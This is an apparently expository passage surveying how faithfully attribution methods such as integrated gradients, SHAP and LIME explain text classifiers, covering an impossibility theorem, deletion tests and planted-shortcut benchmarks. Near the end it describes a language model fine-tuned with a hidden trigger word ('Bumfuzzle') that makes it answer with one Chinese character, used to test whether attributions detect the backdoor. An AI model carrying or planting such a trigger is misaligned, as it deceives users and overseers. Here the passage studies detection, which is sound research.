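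The user wants to know how the output responds when one feature $x_j$ moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value and the others stay fixed. She has two candidate behaviours in mind, such as "rises" and "falls", and must choose between them from the scores alone. Her specificity is the probability that she correctly accepts the first behaviour, in the worst case over all models that have it. Her sensitivity is the corresponding probability for the second. The theorem states that

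$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin already reaches 1.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take a continuous range of values around the current one, and the baseline must have some weight outside the neighbourhood. Second, whatever the model does inside the neighbourhood, the class of possible models must include some that do the same there and continue in two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can satisfy the second assumption.

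An example with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Let $t$ measure how effusive the thanks in a comment are, with the baseline at $t=0$ and the comment at $t=1$. One classifier's logit falls steadily from 0 at the baseline to −1.5 at the comment, and keeps falling. Another's also starts at 0, but falls to −2 at $t=0.8$ and then rises, passing −1.5 at $t=1$. With a single feature, completeness requires the score to equal the logit at the comment minus the logit at the baseline, so $t$ gets −1.5 from both classifiers. Slightly more effusive thanks would lower the first logit and raise the second, but the auditor can't tell from the score which classifier she has.

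The full proof does the same for any pair of behaviours. It keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed, then changes the function between that region and the baseline until the score reaches any chosen value. If the model ignores all other features, completeness and linearity together require the entire change to be attributed to $x_j$.

Scores don't drift from true contributions in linear classifiers because the slope is the same everywhere. If the difference from the baseline is known and non-zero, dividing the score $w_j(x_j-x_j')$ by it gives $w_j$, which determines how any change to feature $j$ affects the output.

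The theorem limits what a user can infer from IG and SHAP scores. Both methods satisfy its two conditions, so Sarpong and Commey misdescribe it when they summarise it as saying that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

The most serious objection to the theorem is that it concerns the worst case. It covers a class of models that includes every piecewise-linear function, many of which no training run would produce. Bilodeau and colleagues respond in part by showing that the problem also arises for a simple family of curves, $ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. Under a mild condition on the baseline, the sign of any complete and linear score differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

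They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tested whether attribution scores could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and IG were close to chance in nearly every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but were also near chance on the images. The experiments included no text classifiers, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in them.

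How far the theorem applies to text depends on the question. Bilodeau and colleagues say that their proof extends to discrete features with more than a few possible values. A position in a comment seems to qualify, since it can hold any of thousands of tokens. The theorem concerns small changes to the input when the baseline is far away, as when an auditor uses IG scores to judge whether "cheers" would work as well as "thanks".

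Deleting a word is different, because the deleted state is the baseline. But Shapley values don't determine the effect of deleting a single word either. "Please" and "thanks" had the same Shapley values whether deleting one of them changed nothing or flipped the classification.

### Asking the model directly

If a question about the model is precise enough, one can answer it by running the model instead of using attribution scores. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change, a question on which IG and SHAP can fail. Ancona and colleagues had already separated such local methods from global ones, which measure a feature's effect relative to a baseline. The theorem shows that a global score can fail to answer a local question.

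For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues propose trying many values of the feature and observing the output. If the output's rate of change has a known limit, the chance of missing a real dependence shrinks geometrically with the number of runs. In their example, they test whether changing the values of ten pixels that may hold a watermark by 5% changes an image classifier's output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs would detect a real dependence more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm.

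*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to the internal components of language models. It trains a ranking of the components to minimise a loss that expresses the result of interest. At each training step, it keeps a random number of the top-ranked components mostly intact and replaces the rest with their values from a different input.

They give two reasons why the theorem doesn't apply to their method. The first is that only the order of the scores matters, so completeness doesn't constrain them. This avoids the theorem's premise, but an ordering can be just as uninformative as scores that satisfy completeness. The second reason is better. Their training directly optimises the task that the user has specified, which is what Bilodeau and colleagues had asked for. However, this takes thousands of training steps in some of their experiments,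 and each new question requires a new loss.

Text classifiers are unusually well suited to direct queries, because many of an auditor's questions are about deleting words. For a comment of 20 tokens, 21 runs give the effect of deleting each token, and another 190 cover every pair. Broader questions can take far more runs. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so testing every single-token replacement in that comment would take about 600,000 runs.

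## What do deletion tests measure, and what do they find?

A deletion test removes words from a text, runs the classifier again and checks whether the output changes as the attribution predicts. The test doesn't require anyone to judge which words should matter, and it works on any classifier that one can run. Most attempts to measure faithfulness use deletion tests. The results for gradient methods are mixed, partly because different tests check different claims.

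### Removing the top words, or keeping only them

The two best-known tests come from *ERASER* (DeYoung and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. Both start from a rationale $R$, which is a set of words that the explanation picks out, usually the $k$ words with the highest scores. Let $p$ be the probability of the class that the classifier predicts for the full text. Comprehensiveness measures how far $p$ falls without the rationale, and sufficiency how far it falls with nothing but the rationale:

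$$\text{comp}(R)=p(x)-p(x_{N\setminus R}),\qquad \text{suff}(R)=p(x)-p(x_R)$$

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

The original linear toy classifier labels "you idiot, please go, thanks" harmless with probability 0.60. The words "thanks" and "please" support this label most. Deleting them lowers the probability to 0.12, so comprehensiveness is 0.48. Keeping only those two words raises it to 0.97, so sufficiency is −0.37. No other pair of words in the comment scores better on either test.

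Suppose the auditor ranks the same exact scores by absolute size. The top two words are then "idiot" and "thanks". Deleting both makes the comment look more harmless, and comprehensiveness drops to −0.19, although only the rule for choosing the rationale has changed. An attribution without signs, such as saliency, can't avoid this problem when a text contains words that count against the verdict.

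Because $k$ is arbitrary, researchers often average over several values. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) does this for comprehensiveness:

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\bigl[p(x)-p(x\text{ without its top }k\text{ words})\bigr]$$

### Testing the sizes of the scores

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the scores only to choose words. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, also tests their sizes. It draws a random change $I$ to the input, uses the scores $\phi$ to predict the effect on the output, and averages the squared error:

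$$\text{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb E_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

An attribution's infidelity depends on which changes to the input are drawn. In the toy classifier, politeness lowers the logit by a total of 2.4 if "please", "thanks" or both occur. If each change deletes one of the four scored words at random, the ablation effects have an infidelity of 0, by construction, and the Shapley values, which give each polite word −1.2, have an infidelity of 0.72. If every change deletes both polite words, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0 and the ablation effects 5.76.

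Sensitivity-n, which Ancona and colleagues proposed in their 2017 comparison, requires the scores of any $n$ features to add up to the effect of removing them together:

$$\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i=f(x)-f(x_{N\setminus S})\quad\text{for every } S \text{ with } |S|=n$$

In the same toy example, $n=1$ requires "please" and "thanks" to score 0 each, but $n=2$ requires their scores to sum to −2.4, so no attribution can meet both requirements. An attribution can meet the requirements for all $n$ only if the features' effects are additive.

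In practice, researchers remove many random sets of $n$ features and compute the correlation between the summed scores and the observed changes. The correlation distinguishes scores that match the changes approximately from scores that don't match them at all, but it no longer tests the scores' absolute size, because multiplying every score by ten leaves it unchanged.

### What the early tests found

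Ancona and colleagues applied Sensitivity-n to image classifiers and two film-review classifiers. On the shallower review classifier, the methods were equivalent and the correlations were close to their maximum for nearly every $n$. This is expected for a nearly linear network, in which each word contributes independently of its context.

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova and colleagues, 2020) then compared methods on deeper models. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) reports that in that study, gradient-based methods were best at finding the tokens whose removal most reduced a transformer's performance.

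Later work was less encouraging. A useful test should at least score a real attribution above random numbers. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, measured how often attributions beat random scores for BERT and two related models on four datasets. On comprehensiveness, gradient × input won 36% of comparisons and integrated gradients (IG) won 43%. On sufficiency, the figures were 30% and 37%. Their versions of the tests count changes in the unexpected direction as 0, which can produce ties. Ties don't count as wins, so win rates below 50% don't prove that the attributions were worse than random.

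Zhao and Aletras proposed softer tests that delete parts of a word's embedding. If a word has a score of 0.8, soft sufficiency keeps each coordinate of its embedding with probability 0.8, and soft comprehensiveness removes each with the same probability. Win rates on comprehensiveness rose to 53% for gradient × input and 52% for IG. DeepLIFT went from one of the lowest rates under the hard test to the highest under the soft one.

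A higher win rate over random attributions is a sign of a better deletion test only if the real attributions are more faithful than the random ones, which is what the test is supposed to find out. Only tests with planted answers, where the true contributions are known, can distinguish a bad test from a bad attribution.

### Language models used as classifiers

More recent studies use language models that generate text. Researchers prompt the model to say whether a review is positive or negative, and use its probability for the answer word as the classifier's output.

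Jantsch and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on film reviews from IMDb. They replaced the embeddings of the top-ranked words with zeros and recorded the probability of the correct answer. They then repeated the test, keeping only the top-ranked words. They left the rest of the prompt intact. The table gives the area under each curve, and the total is the second area minus the first. The last column gives the total for SQuAD, where the model answers a question about a passage.

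| Method | IMDb, top words removed (lower is better) | IMDb, only top words kept (higher is better) | IMDb total | SQuAD total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 84.44 | 85.93 | 1.49 | 1.75 |
| Gradient | 84.52 | 84.58 | 0.06 | −3.27 |
| Gradient × input | 82.65 | 84.34 | 1.69 | 29.15 |
| IG | 81.29 | 92.41 | 11.12 | 61.61 |
| Jantsch and colleagues' method | 69.34 | 99.51 | 30.17 | 74.78 |

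With the same model, gradient × input was barely distinguishable from random scores on IMDb but far better than random on SQuAD. Jantsch and colleagues point out that the answer to a SQuAD question sits in one short span, while the sentiment of a review is spread over many words. They also acknowledge that zeroed embeddings may be unlike anything the model has seen. To address this, they compared their method with a different kind of intervention and found good agreement, but they made this comparison only for attention heads, not for words.

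IG's advantage over random scores on IMDb came mostly from the test that keeps words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found a sharper version of this pattern. It removed or restored 5% of a review's tokens at a time and recorded how often the model's verdict differed from the original. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on IMDb, the area under the resulting curve for removal was 0.169 for IG, 0.177 for random scores and 0.193 for gradient × input, where higher is better. For restoring, where lower is better, it was 0.13 for both gradient methods and 0.17 for random scores. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, IG again did worse than random scores on removal and better on restoring.

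A likely explanation is that long reviews are redundant. A few of the right words are enough to show that a review is negative, but removing them from a long review still leaves plenty of complaints. IG may also have been at a disadvantage because Huang and Chan computed it with only 16 steps, below the usual range.

### Beating random words

In the table above, a method that knew nothing about the model still kept about 86% of the probability. A high raw score is therefore uninformative without a random control. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, build the control into the test. They keep the top 20% of tokens and measure how much of the prediction survives:

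$$\text{retention}(R)=\frac{p(x_R)-p(\text{empty text})}{p(x)-p(\text{empty text})}$$

They then do the same for 50 random sets of equal size. The win rate is the share of random sets that retain less than the explanation does. In their example, a classifier assigns "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a positive probability of 0.78. The probability is 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 0.50 with an empty text, so retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. If 46 of the 50 random sets retain less, the win rate is 92%.

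Basu and Chakraborty ran the test on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets, using attention and gradient scores. With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and score type had a win rate below 50%, meaning the explanation was worse than random. Gradient scores accounted for 14 of these, which is half of all the gradient combinations. In these gradient cases, the highest scores often went to function words at the start of the sentence.

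Yet the other half includes some excellent results. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gradient's win rate was 42% on news topics, 46% on short film reviews, 47% on IMDb and 97% on e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. For Qwen 2.5 on IMDb, it was 91%. These results vary too much to support a general verdict on the gradient, so an auditor has to test the method on the model and task at hand.

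The results also depend on how the test removes words. Instead of deleting the other 80% of the tokens, one can replace them with tokens from other texts, excluding words that give away a label. Basu and Chakraborty call this retrieval infill. It keeps the text at its original length, although the replacements can still carry hints about the class. For Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, switching from deletion to infill cut attention's win rate from 86% to 43%, while the gradient's stayed at 83 to 84%. Attention therefore looked slightly better than the gradient under deletion but worse than random under infill.

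Basu and Chakraborty recommend running both versions and trusting a result more if the two agree. The rule is sensible, but their check of it is weak. They first look at four cases in which the gradient picked the word "a" over adjectives such as "gorgeous", and count it as a success that both versions gave a win rate of 0%. This assumes in advance that the gradient was wrong in those cases, because its choices look implausible. That assumption is unsafe, since in their own data for three models on e-SNLI, the win rate had almost no correlation with how well the chosen words matched those that people had marked.

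A win rate above 50% is also a weak standard. It shows that the top fifth of the words usually retains more of the prediction than a random fifth does, but it gives little information about the size of any one score.

### Scores that keep more words

Huang and Chan found that the soft tests are also flawed. A word's score determines how much of it stays in the text, so a method with larger average scores keeps more of the text. On IMDb with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average, and IG kept 18. Consistent with this flaw, random scores did better on soft sufficiency, 0.132 against 0.089.

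Their remedy is to raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each text so that the average score equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens and $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, between 0 and 1. Every method then keeps the same expected amount of text. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

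The correction doesn't remove every effect of scale. Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives each word half as much. The correction changes the second method's scores to about 0.72, 0.61 and 0.46 to match the first method's average of 0.6. The test then treats the two explanations differently, even though their original scores were proportional. The test also requires scores between 0 and 1, so minus signs must be removed first, and it can't check whether a word is suppressive.

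With the amount of text controlled, gradient × input and IG both beat random scores on sufficiency but lost to them on comprehensiveness for short film reviews, in both Llama and Mistral. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B on IMDb, IG beat random scores on both tests, while gradient × input beat them on neither. Huang and Chan's own method had the best average on comprehensiveness in the two smaller models, but they had chosen its number of layers for each dataset and model based on its results on the same tests.

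They also ran a version that fixes the attention weights at their values for the original text. On IMDb, both gradient methods then beat random scores on both tests in the two smaller models, although one margin was only 0.312 to 0.309. This version measures only the content that words pass on, so it would miss a word like "thanks", which lowered the small attention head's output just by drawing attention away from the insult.

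### Text unlike the training text

A classifier learns from whole sentences, so its output on the fragments left by deletion may have little to do with how it processed the original. Crothers and colleagues give the example of "The beautiful images and solemn words", which a sentiment classifier rates 99% positive. IG ranks "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest. Replacing these three words with the unknown-word token lowers the rating to 72%, but replacing more words raises it again, to 95% when only "words" is left. The predicted label stays positive throughout, even though IG seems to have found the right words.

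They also measured how far masked texts move from the originals inside BERT and RoBERTa. They averaged each text's activations in the second-to-last layer and compared the average with the centre of the dataset. Masking half the tokens moved the texts further from that centre in all eight combinations of model and dataset.

This makes it risky to compare models by their test results. Crothers and colleagues masked words in order of their IG scores until the model's prediction changed, then recorded the percentage of words still unmasked, with a score of 0 if the prediction never changed. On Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, BERT averaged 30.4 and RoBERTa 11.8, though the two were about equally accurate. Zeros lowered RoBERTa's average more, because its prediction never changed on 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT. The test counted those comments as complete failures of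 the explanation, and earlier researchers had taken such gaps between the models as a sign that RoBERTa is less interpretable.

About nine in ten comments in that dataset are harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment seldom makes it toxic. (The toy comment is an exception, because it contains an insult that the polite words had offset.) A classifier that still labels such a comment harmless after words are removed is right to do so, but its explanations score worse on the test. Crothers and colleagues still consider the tests meaningful for comparing explanations of the same model. That is safer than comparing models, but the attention scores on e-SNLI show that changing how words are removed can reverse a comparison even within one model.

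### Retraining and its costs

One remedy is to train the classifier on texts with words removed, so that such texts are no longer unusual for it. ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2019, removes the highest-scored features from every training and test example, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls further than it does after removing random features, the highest-scored features contained useful information.

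The main drawback is that the retrained model is different from the one being explained. Suppose a toxicity classifier relies on "thanks" and ignores "cheers", although both mark polite comments. If "thanks" is removed everywhere, the new classifier could learn to use "cheers" instead, and its accuracy might not fall. An explanation that highlighted "thanks" would then score poorly on ROAR, even though the original classifier used that word.

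Madsen, Meade and colleagues adapted the procedure to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2022). They masked some tokens, retrained the model, used the retrained model to compute new scores, and masked more tokens, so that substitutes such as "cheers" would be identified in later rounds. Across eight datasets, with RoBERTa and an older recurrent network, they found that a method's faithfulness depended on both the model and the task. The 2026 results for language models are consistent with this.

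Retraining is also slow, since testing five methods at five levels of masking with five random seeds takes 125 training runs. The result is an average over a dataset, so an auditor can't use it to check whether the explanation of one disputed comment is right.

F-Fidelity, a 2025 method, fine-tunes the model on damaged inputs instead of retraining it for every level of removal. Basu and Chakraborty say this takes hours for each configuration, while their own test takes minutes. They also object that the results describe the fine-tuned model, while an auditor wants to know about the model in use.

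A developer can avoid that objection by including masked texts in the original fine-tuning and deploying the resulting classifier. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar fine-tuned classifiers this way on 16 datasets in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2024). Attribution methods that mask words became more faithful, as one would expect once masked texts are normal input. This seems the best of the remedies, but an outside auditor can't apply it to a classifier already in use.

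### When the tests reverse each other

Some of the tests would still disagree with better data, because they check different claims. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a model that has four features and outputs 20 when all of them are present. Removing only the first, second, third or fourth feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. But keeping only the first two features gives an output of 1, while keeping only the last two gives 6.

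Explanation A scores the four features 12, 3, 2 and 1, which are their exact ablation effects. Explanation B scores them 2, 1, 4 and 3. Each rationale consists of the two highest-scoring features, so A's contains the first two and B's contains the last two.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, one feature removed at a time (lower is better) | 0 | 28 | A |
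| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 20 − 6 = 14 | 20 − 1 = 19 | B |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 20 − 1 = 19 | 20 − 6 = 14 | B |

Explanation A has a perfect infidelity score but does worse than B on the other two tests. The last two features are largely interchangeable, like "please" and "thanks" in the toy politeness example. Removing either alone lowers the output by only 2 or 1, but removing both lowers it by 19. Removing one feature at a time doesn't show this joint effect, so A ranks the two features last. B's scores are wrong for every feature removed alone, but B correctly identifies the pair whose joint removal lowers the output more.

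Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also rank the same explanations differently. A third explanation, consisting of the two middle features, scores better than B on sufficiency (13) but worse on comprehensiveness (15).

Shanklin and colleagues argue that each test fits a different reading of the scores, so none is the correct measure of faithfulness. Infidelity suits people who read the scores as predictions of what each removal would do, and comprehensiveness suits people who use them to find the features that the verdict depends on. They describe each test by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in the output counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Users of a test should be able to justify these choices by the purpose of the explanation.

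### Reasons for turning down a loan

Their example is the adverse action notice, the letter in which an American lender must state its principal reasons for refusing credit. The official interpretation of the rules requires those reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This means the reasons must be faithful, but the interpretation doesn't specify how to test whether they are.

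The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure groups related inputs into factors such as credit history. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and an approved reference applicant's score among these factors, then names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to choosing the notice that does best on a particular deletion test. The test replaces random groups of factors with the reference applicant's values and measures how strongly the fall in the risk score correlates with the share of the named factors in each group.

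The reference applicant is the easier part of this test to check against the law and its purposes. A notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and it should help applicants see where they fell short. Both purposes favour comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, and one of the methods in the official interpretation compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its own illustration uses an applicant at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure.

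The law is less helpful with interactions. Lenders don't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice lists reasons without their sizes, and the rules don't require Shapley shares. In the earlier credit example, those shares kept both interacting factors off the notice, although correcting either one would have helped the applicant most. Ranking factors by their ablation effects would fix that case, but it would fail when two factors are both bad and either alone is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting just one of them would change nothing, so the notice would mention neither.

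Shanklin and colleagues give a lender a good reason to change the reference applicant. But they don't resolve this conflict or settle the other two choices in the test, so their argument isn't a complete procedure for deciding whether a notice is faithful.

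## How do gradient methods fare when the true contributions are known?

Researchers can tell a bad explanation from a bad test by setting up cases where they know the correct attribution in advance. They can train a classifier to rely on a word they chose, join texts whose labels they know, or set a network's weights by hand.

### Planted shortcuts

Text classifiers often learn shortcuts. For example, BERT models trained on IMDb film reviews largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "7 / 10". In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted shortcuts like this and checked whether attribution methods could find them.

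They used short film-review sentences (from a dataset called SST-2), full-length IMDb reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They invented tokens such as "#0" and "#1", which occur in none of these texts. To make a synthetic example, they picked a real text at random, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label according to one of three rules:

- **Single token:** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
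- **Token in context:** the same rule applies, but only if a third invented token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The synthetic examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two rules that need a pair of tokens, some ordinary texts also received one token of the pair and kept their labels, so that the classifier would learn to ignore that token when it appeared alone.

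They then trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, and checked that both had learned the shortcuts. Every classifier was at least 99.7% accurate on test texts that all contained a shortcut. Classifiers trained only on the original data got 50% on those texts, which is chance, so only the shortcuts could have revealed the label. In about half of the synthetic texts, however, the original words support the same label as the shortcut and might also have contributed to the prediction. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only shortcuts that contradicted the original label, and the results were very similar.

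Precision is the share of the planted tokens that a method ranks at the top. If a text contains two planted tokens, for example, precision is the share of them among the two highest-scored tokens. The table shows precision averaged over the nine combinations of dataset and rule, calculated from the paper's results. The integrated gradients (IG) rows are for attributions of the logit.

| Score | BERT | LSTM |
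|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of the gradient | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Mean of the gradient | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| IG, padding baseline | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| IG, mask baseline (unknown-word token for the LSTM) | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The L2 norm was nearly perfect for BERT, far better than IG and gradient × input, but it did worse than both for the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections carry activations past each layer unchanged.

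Layer normalisation may be another reason, because it pushes gradient × input scores close to 0 when they are computed on BERT's summed input embeddings. The L2 norm doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't multiply by the embedding.

This would also explain why IG with a zero baseline had exactly the same precision as gradient × input in all nine BERT tests. If rescaling the input doesn't change a network's output, the gradients along IG's path all point in the same direction and differ only in size. For example, the gradient halfway along the path is twice as large as the gradient at the end. IG therefore multiplies every gradient × input score by nearly the same number, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

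The L2 norm has no sign, but this was not a disadvantage here because the planted tokens always supported the label. In the LSTM, it typically found one token of a pair and missed the other. On average, a reader had to go through the top 50 tokens to find both tokens of an ordered pair in an IMDb review.

Some seemingly minor settings mattered too. Explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered IG's average precision for BERT with a mask baseline from 0.65 to 0.43, but using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference. Bastings and colleagues also think poor settings explain why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who averaged over the embedding coordinates, found single-token shortcuts in SST-2 only 12 to 13% of the time.

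### Texts joined together

Planted shortcuts test whether a method finds the right tokens. *TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) also tested whether the scores have the right sign. Each input was a "mosaic" of two or four texts, half from a target class and half from other classes, and the method explained the classifier's output for the target class. Evidence for that class (positive scores) should come from the target texts, and evidence against it (negative scores) from the others. The mosaics included only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly when each was input alone.

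For text $i$, let $P_i$ be the sum of its positive scores and $N_i$ the total size of its negative scores, both divided by the text's length. The TextFocus score is the share of all attribution that has the expected sign:

$$\text{TextFocus}=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{target}}P_i+\sum_{i\notin\text{target}}N_i}{\sum_i (P_i+N_i)}$$

Random scores get about 0.5. The classifiers were versions of DistilBERT, and the table shows the average scores of the two best methods:

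| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | Tweets sorted by emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, unknown-word baseline | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |

The other four methods (gradient × input, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP and the mean of the gradient) scored close to 0.5 on every dataset. Gradient SHAP averages gradients at random points between the baseline and noisy copies of the input.

DeepLIFT's failure is unsurprising because its completeness guarantee doesn't cover networks that multiply activations. Gradient SHAP's failure is more surprising, because without the added noise and with a single baseline, its average over many samples would equal IG. This suggests that the noise or the number of samples caused the failure.

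IG's high score depends on what the classifier has learned. On SST-2 mosaics, IG scored 0.91 with the trained DistilBERT but 0.51 with a randomly initialised one. Mariotti and colleagues chose IG's baseline using results from the same test, but IG also did well with the other four special tokens they tried as baselines.

The assumption that every text contains evidence for only one class is less safe. A negative review may praise the acting, and a method that correctly gives this praise a positive score will be marked down. Long reviews are more likely to contain mixed opinions, which may partly explain why both methods did worse on IMDb than on SST-2.

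The L2 norm can't do well on this test because its scores are never negative. Its TextFocus score is the target texts' share of the total, which will be near 0.5 unless those texts happen to have larger gradients. Without negative scores, the L2 norm also can't show which sentences count against a prediction, even though it is the best method for finding shortcuts in BERT.

### Networks built by hand

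In a trained classifier, we may know which words matter but not how much each one matters. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) sets the weights of small networks by hand so that each computes a known formula from a table of numbers, and the squared error of every attribution score can be measured. On networks that compute a weighted sum, IG, gradient × input and DeepLIFT had no error, as expected for a linear function.

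They also built networks in which one feature cancels another. Here is a toxicity version:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(2.4\,[\text{idiot}]-100\,[\text{thanks}]\bigr)$$

If a comment contains only "idiot", the output is 2.4. Adding "thanks" lowers it to 0. With a baseline of neither word, the scores are:

| Score | "idiot" | "thanks" |
|---|---|---|
| True values by Lee and colleagues' definition | 2.4 | −2.4 |
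| Ablation effect | 0 | −2.4 |
| Shapley value | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Gradient × input, IG and DeepLIFT | 0 | 0 |

The gradient methods miss the suppression completely. Along IG's path, the ReLU's input is negative from the start, so every derivative is 0. Completeness still holds, because the output is 0 at both the baseline and the input. On these networks, all three gradient methods had an average squared error of 0.175, while an estimate of the Shapley value had an error of 0.055.

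When Lee and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same data, IG's error fell to 0.060, slightly below that of the Shapley estimate (0.068). They suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients vanish. This is encouraging, but the networks had only three hidden layers and didn't process text.

Even when we know every weight in a network, the "true" contributions depend on how we choose to divide the effect of an interaction between features. For cancellation, Lee and colleagues add the cancelled feature before the cancelling one. In another test, where one feature changes the weight of a second, they start with the feature that changes the weight. The gradient methods had no error on that test with the hand-built networks, while the Shapley estimate had an error of 0.073. Exact Shapley values average over both orders, so they would have had errors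 on both tests.

The hand-built networks also exposed a software problem. Lee and colleagues made a classifier in which some inputs raise the logits of all classes equally, so they can't affect the probabilities. DeepLIFT should give these inputs scores of 0, but with the default settings in the Captum toolkit, the squared error was 62.9. It fell to 0.99 when they explained the logits, and to 0 when they also applied the normalisation step that DeepLIFT's inventors recommend for logits.

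### A trigger word in a language model

For text, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to answer with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". They trained two versions. The first was as good at school mathematics as the original model, with about 50% of answers correct. They trained the second harder to respond to the trigger, and its accuracy in mathematics fell to 8%. For each method, they computed the trigger's score relative to the positive scores in the prompt:

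| Method | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley value (estimated) | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP (Shapley values estimated with a linear model) | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| IG | −0.006 | 0.040 |

IG was the worst of the five methods for both versions. The first version is weak evidence, because even the ablation effects, which are measured directly by running the model, gave the trigger only 0.078. Many other tokens evidently affected that model's output, so a low score for the trigger isn't necessarily wrong.

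In the second version, the trigger was the only token whose removal mattered, but IG still assigned it almost no attribution. Lee and colleagues think the straight path between token embeddings causes this. They used only an empty string or a space as the baseline, so their results don't show whether another baseline would have helped.

*Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning* (Datta, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2025 workshop) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It studies in-context learning, where a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without further training, and reports that IG reliably captures how much each example influences the prediction. Later examples generally got higher scores, which matches what other researchers found without gradients. This finding and the less favourable one can both be right, because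 an example's score is the sum of many tokens' scores, and the errors in those may partly cancel.

### Exact scores for the wrong function

Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a linear film-review probe on GPT-2's SAE features. Because the probe is linear, IG, gradient × input and SHAP all give each feature's exact contribution to its logit. The researchers wanted to know whether those scores also predict what the features do inside GPT-2.

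They tested 116 features that had non-zero weights in the probe and were active in at least 5% of the sentences. For each feature, they raised its activation at the last token, converted the features back into GPT-2's own activations and ran the remaining layers. They then measured how much this changed the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful" as the next word.

The sizes of the average scores had a rank correlation of only 0.256 with the sizes of the effects. With signs included, the correlation was −0.054, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

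This is consistent with the proof that the scores are exact for a linear model, because the proof applies only to the probe, not to GPT-2. A feature that reliably indicates a positive review can get a large weight in the probe but have little effect on whether GPT-2 gives "wonderful" a higher probability than "awful".

Averaging is another reason for the poor result on direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's score over 2,000 sentences, which for a linear probe gives

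$$w_j\,\bigl(\text{mean activation in those sentences}-\text{mean activation in the baseline sentences}\bigr)$$

Both sets of sentences come from the same dataset, so the difference between their means should be small and its sign mostly due to chance. In the earlier forum example, the scores of "thanks" also average to 0 over all comments, although the word's weight is negative.

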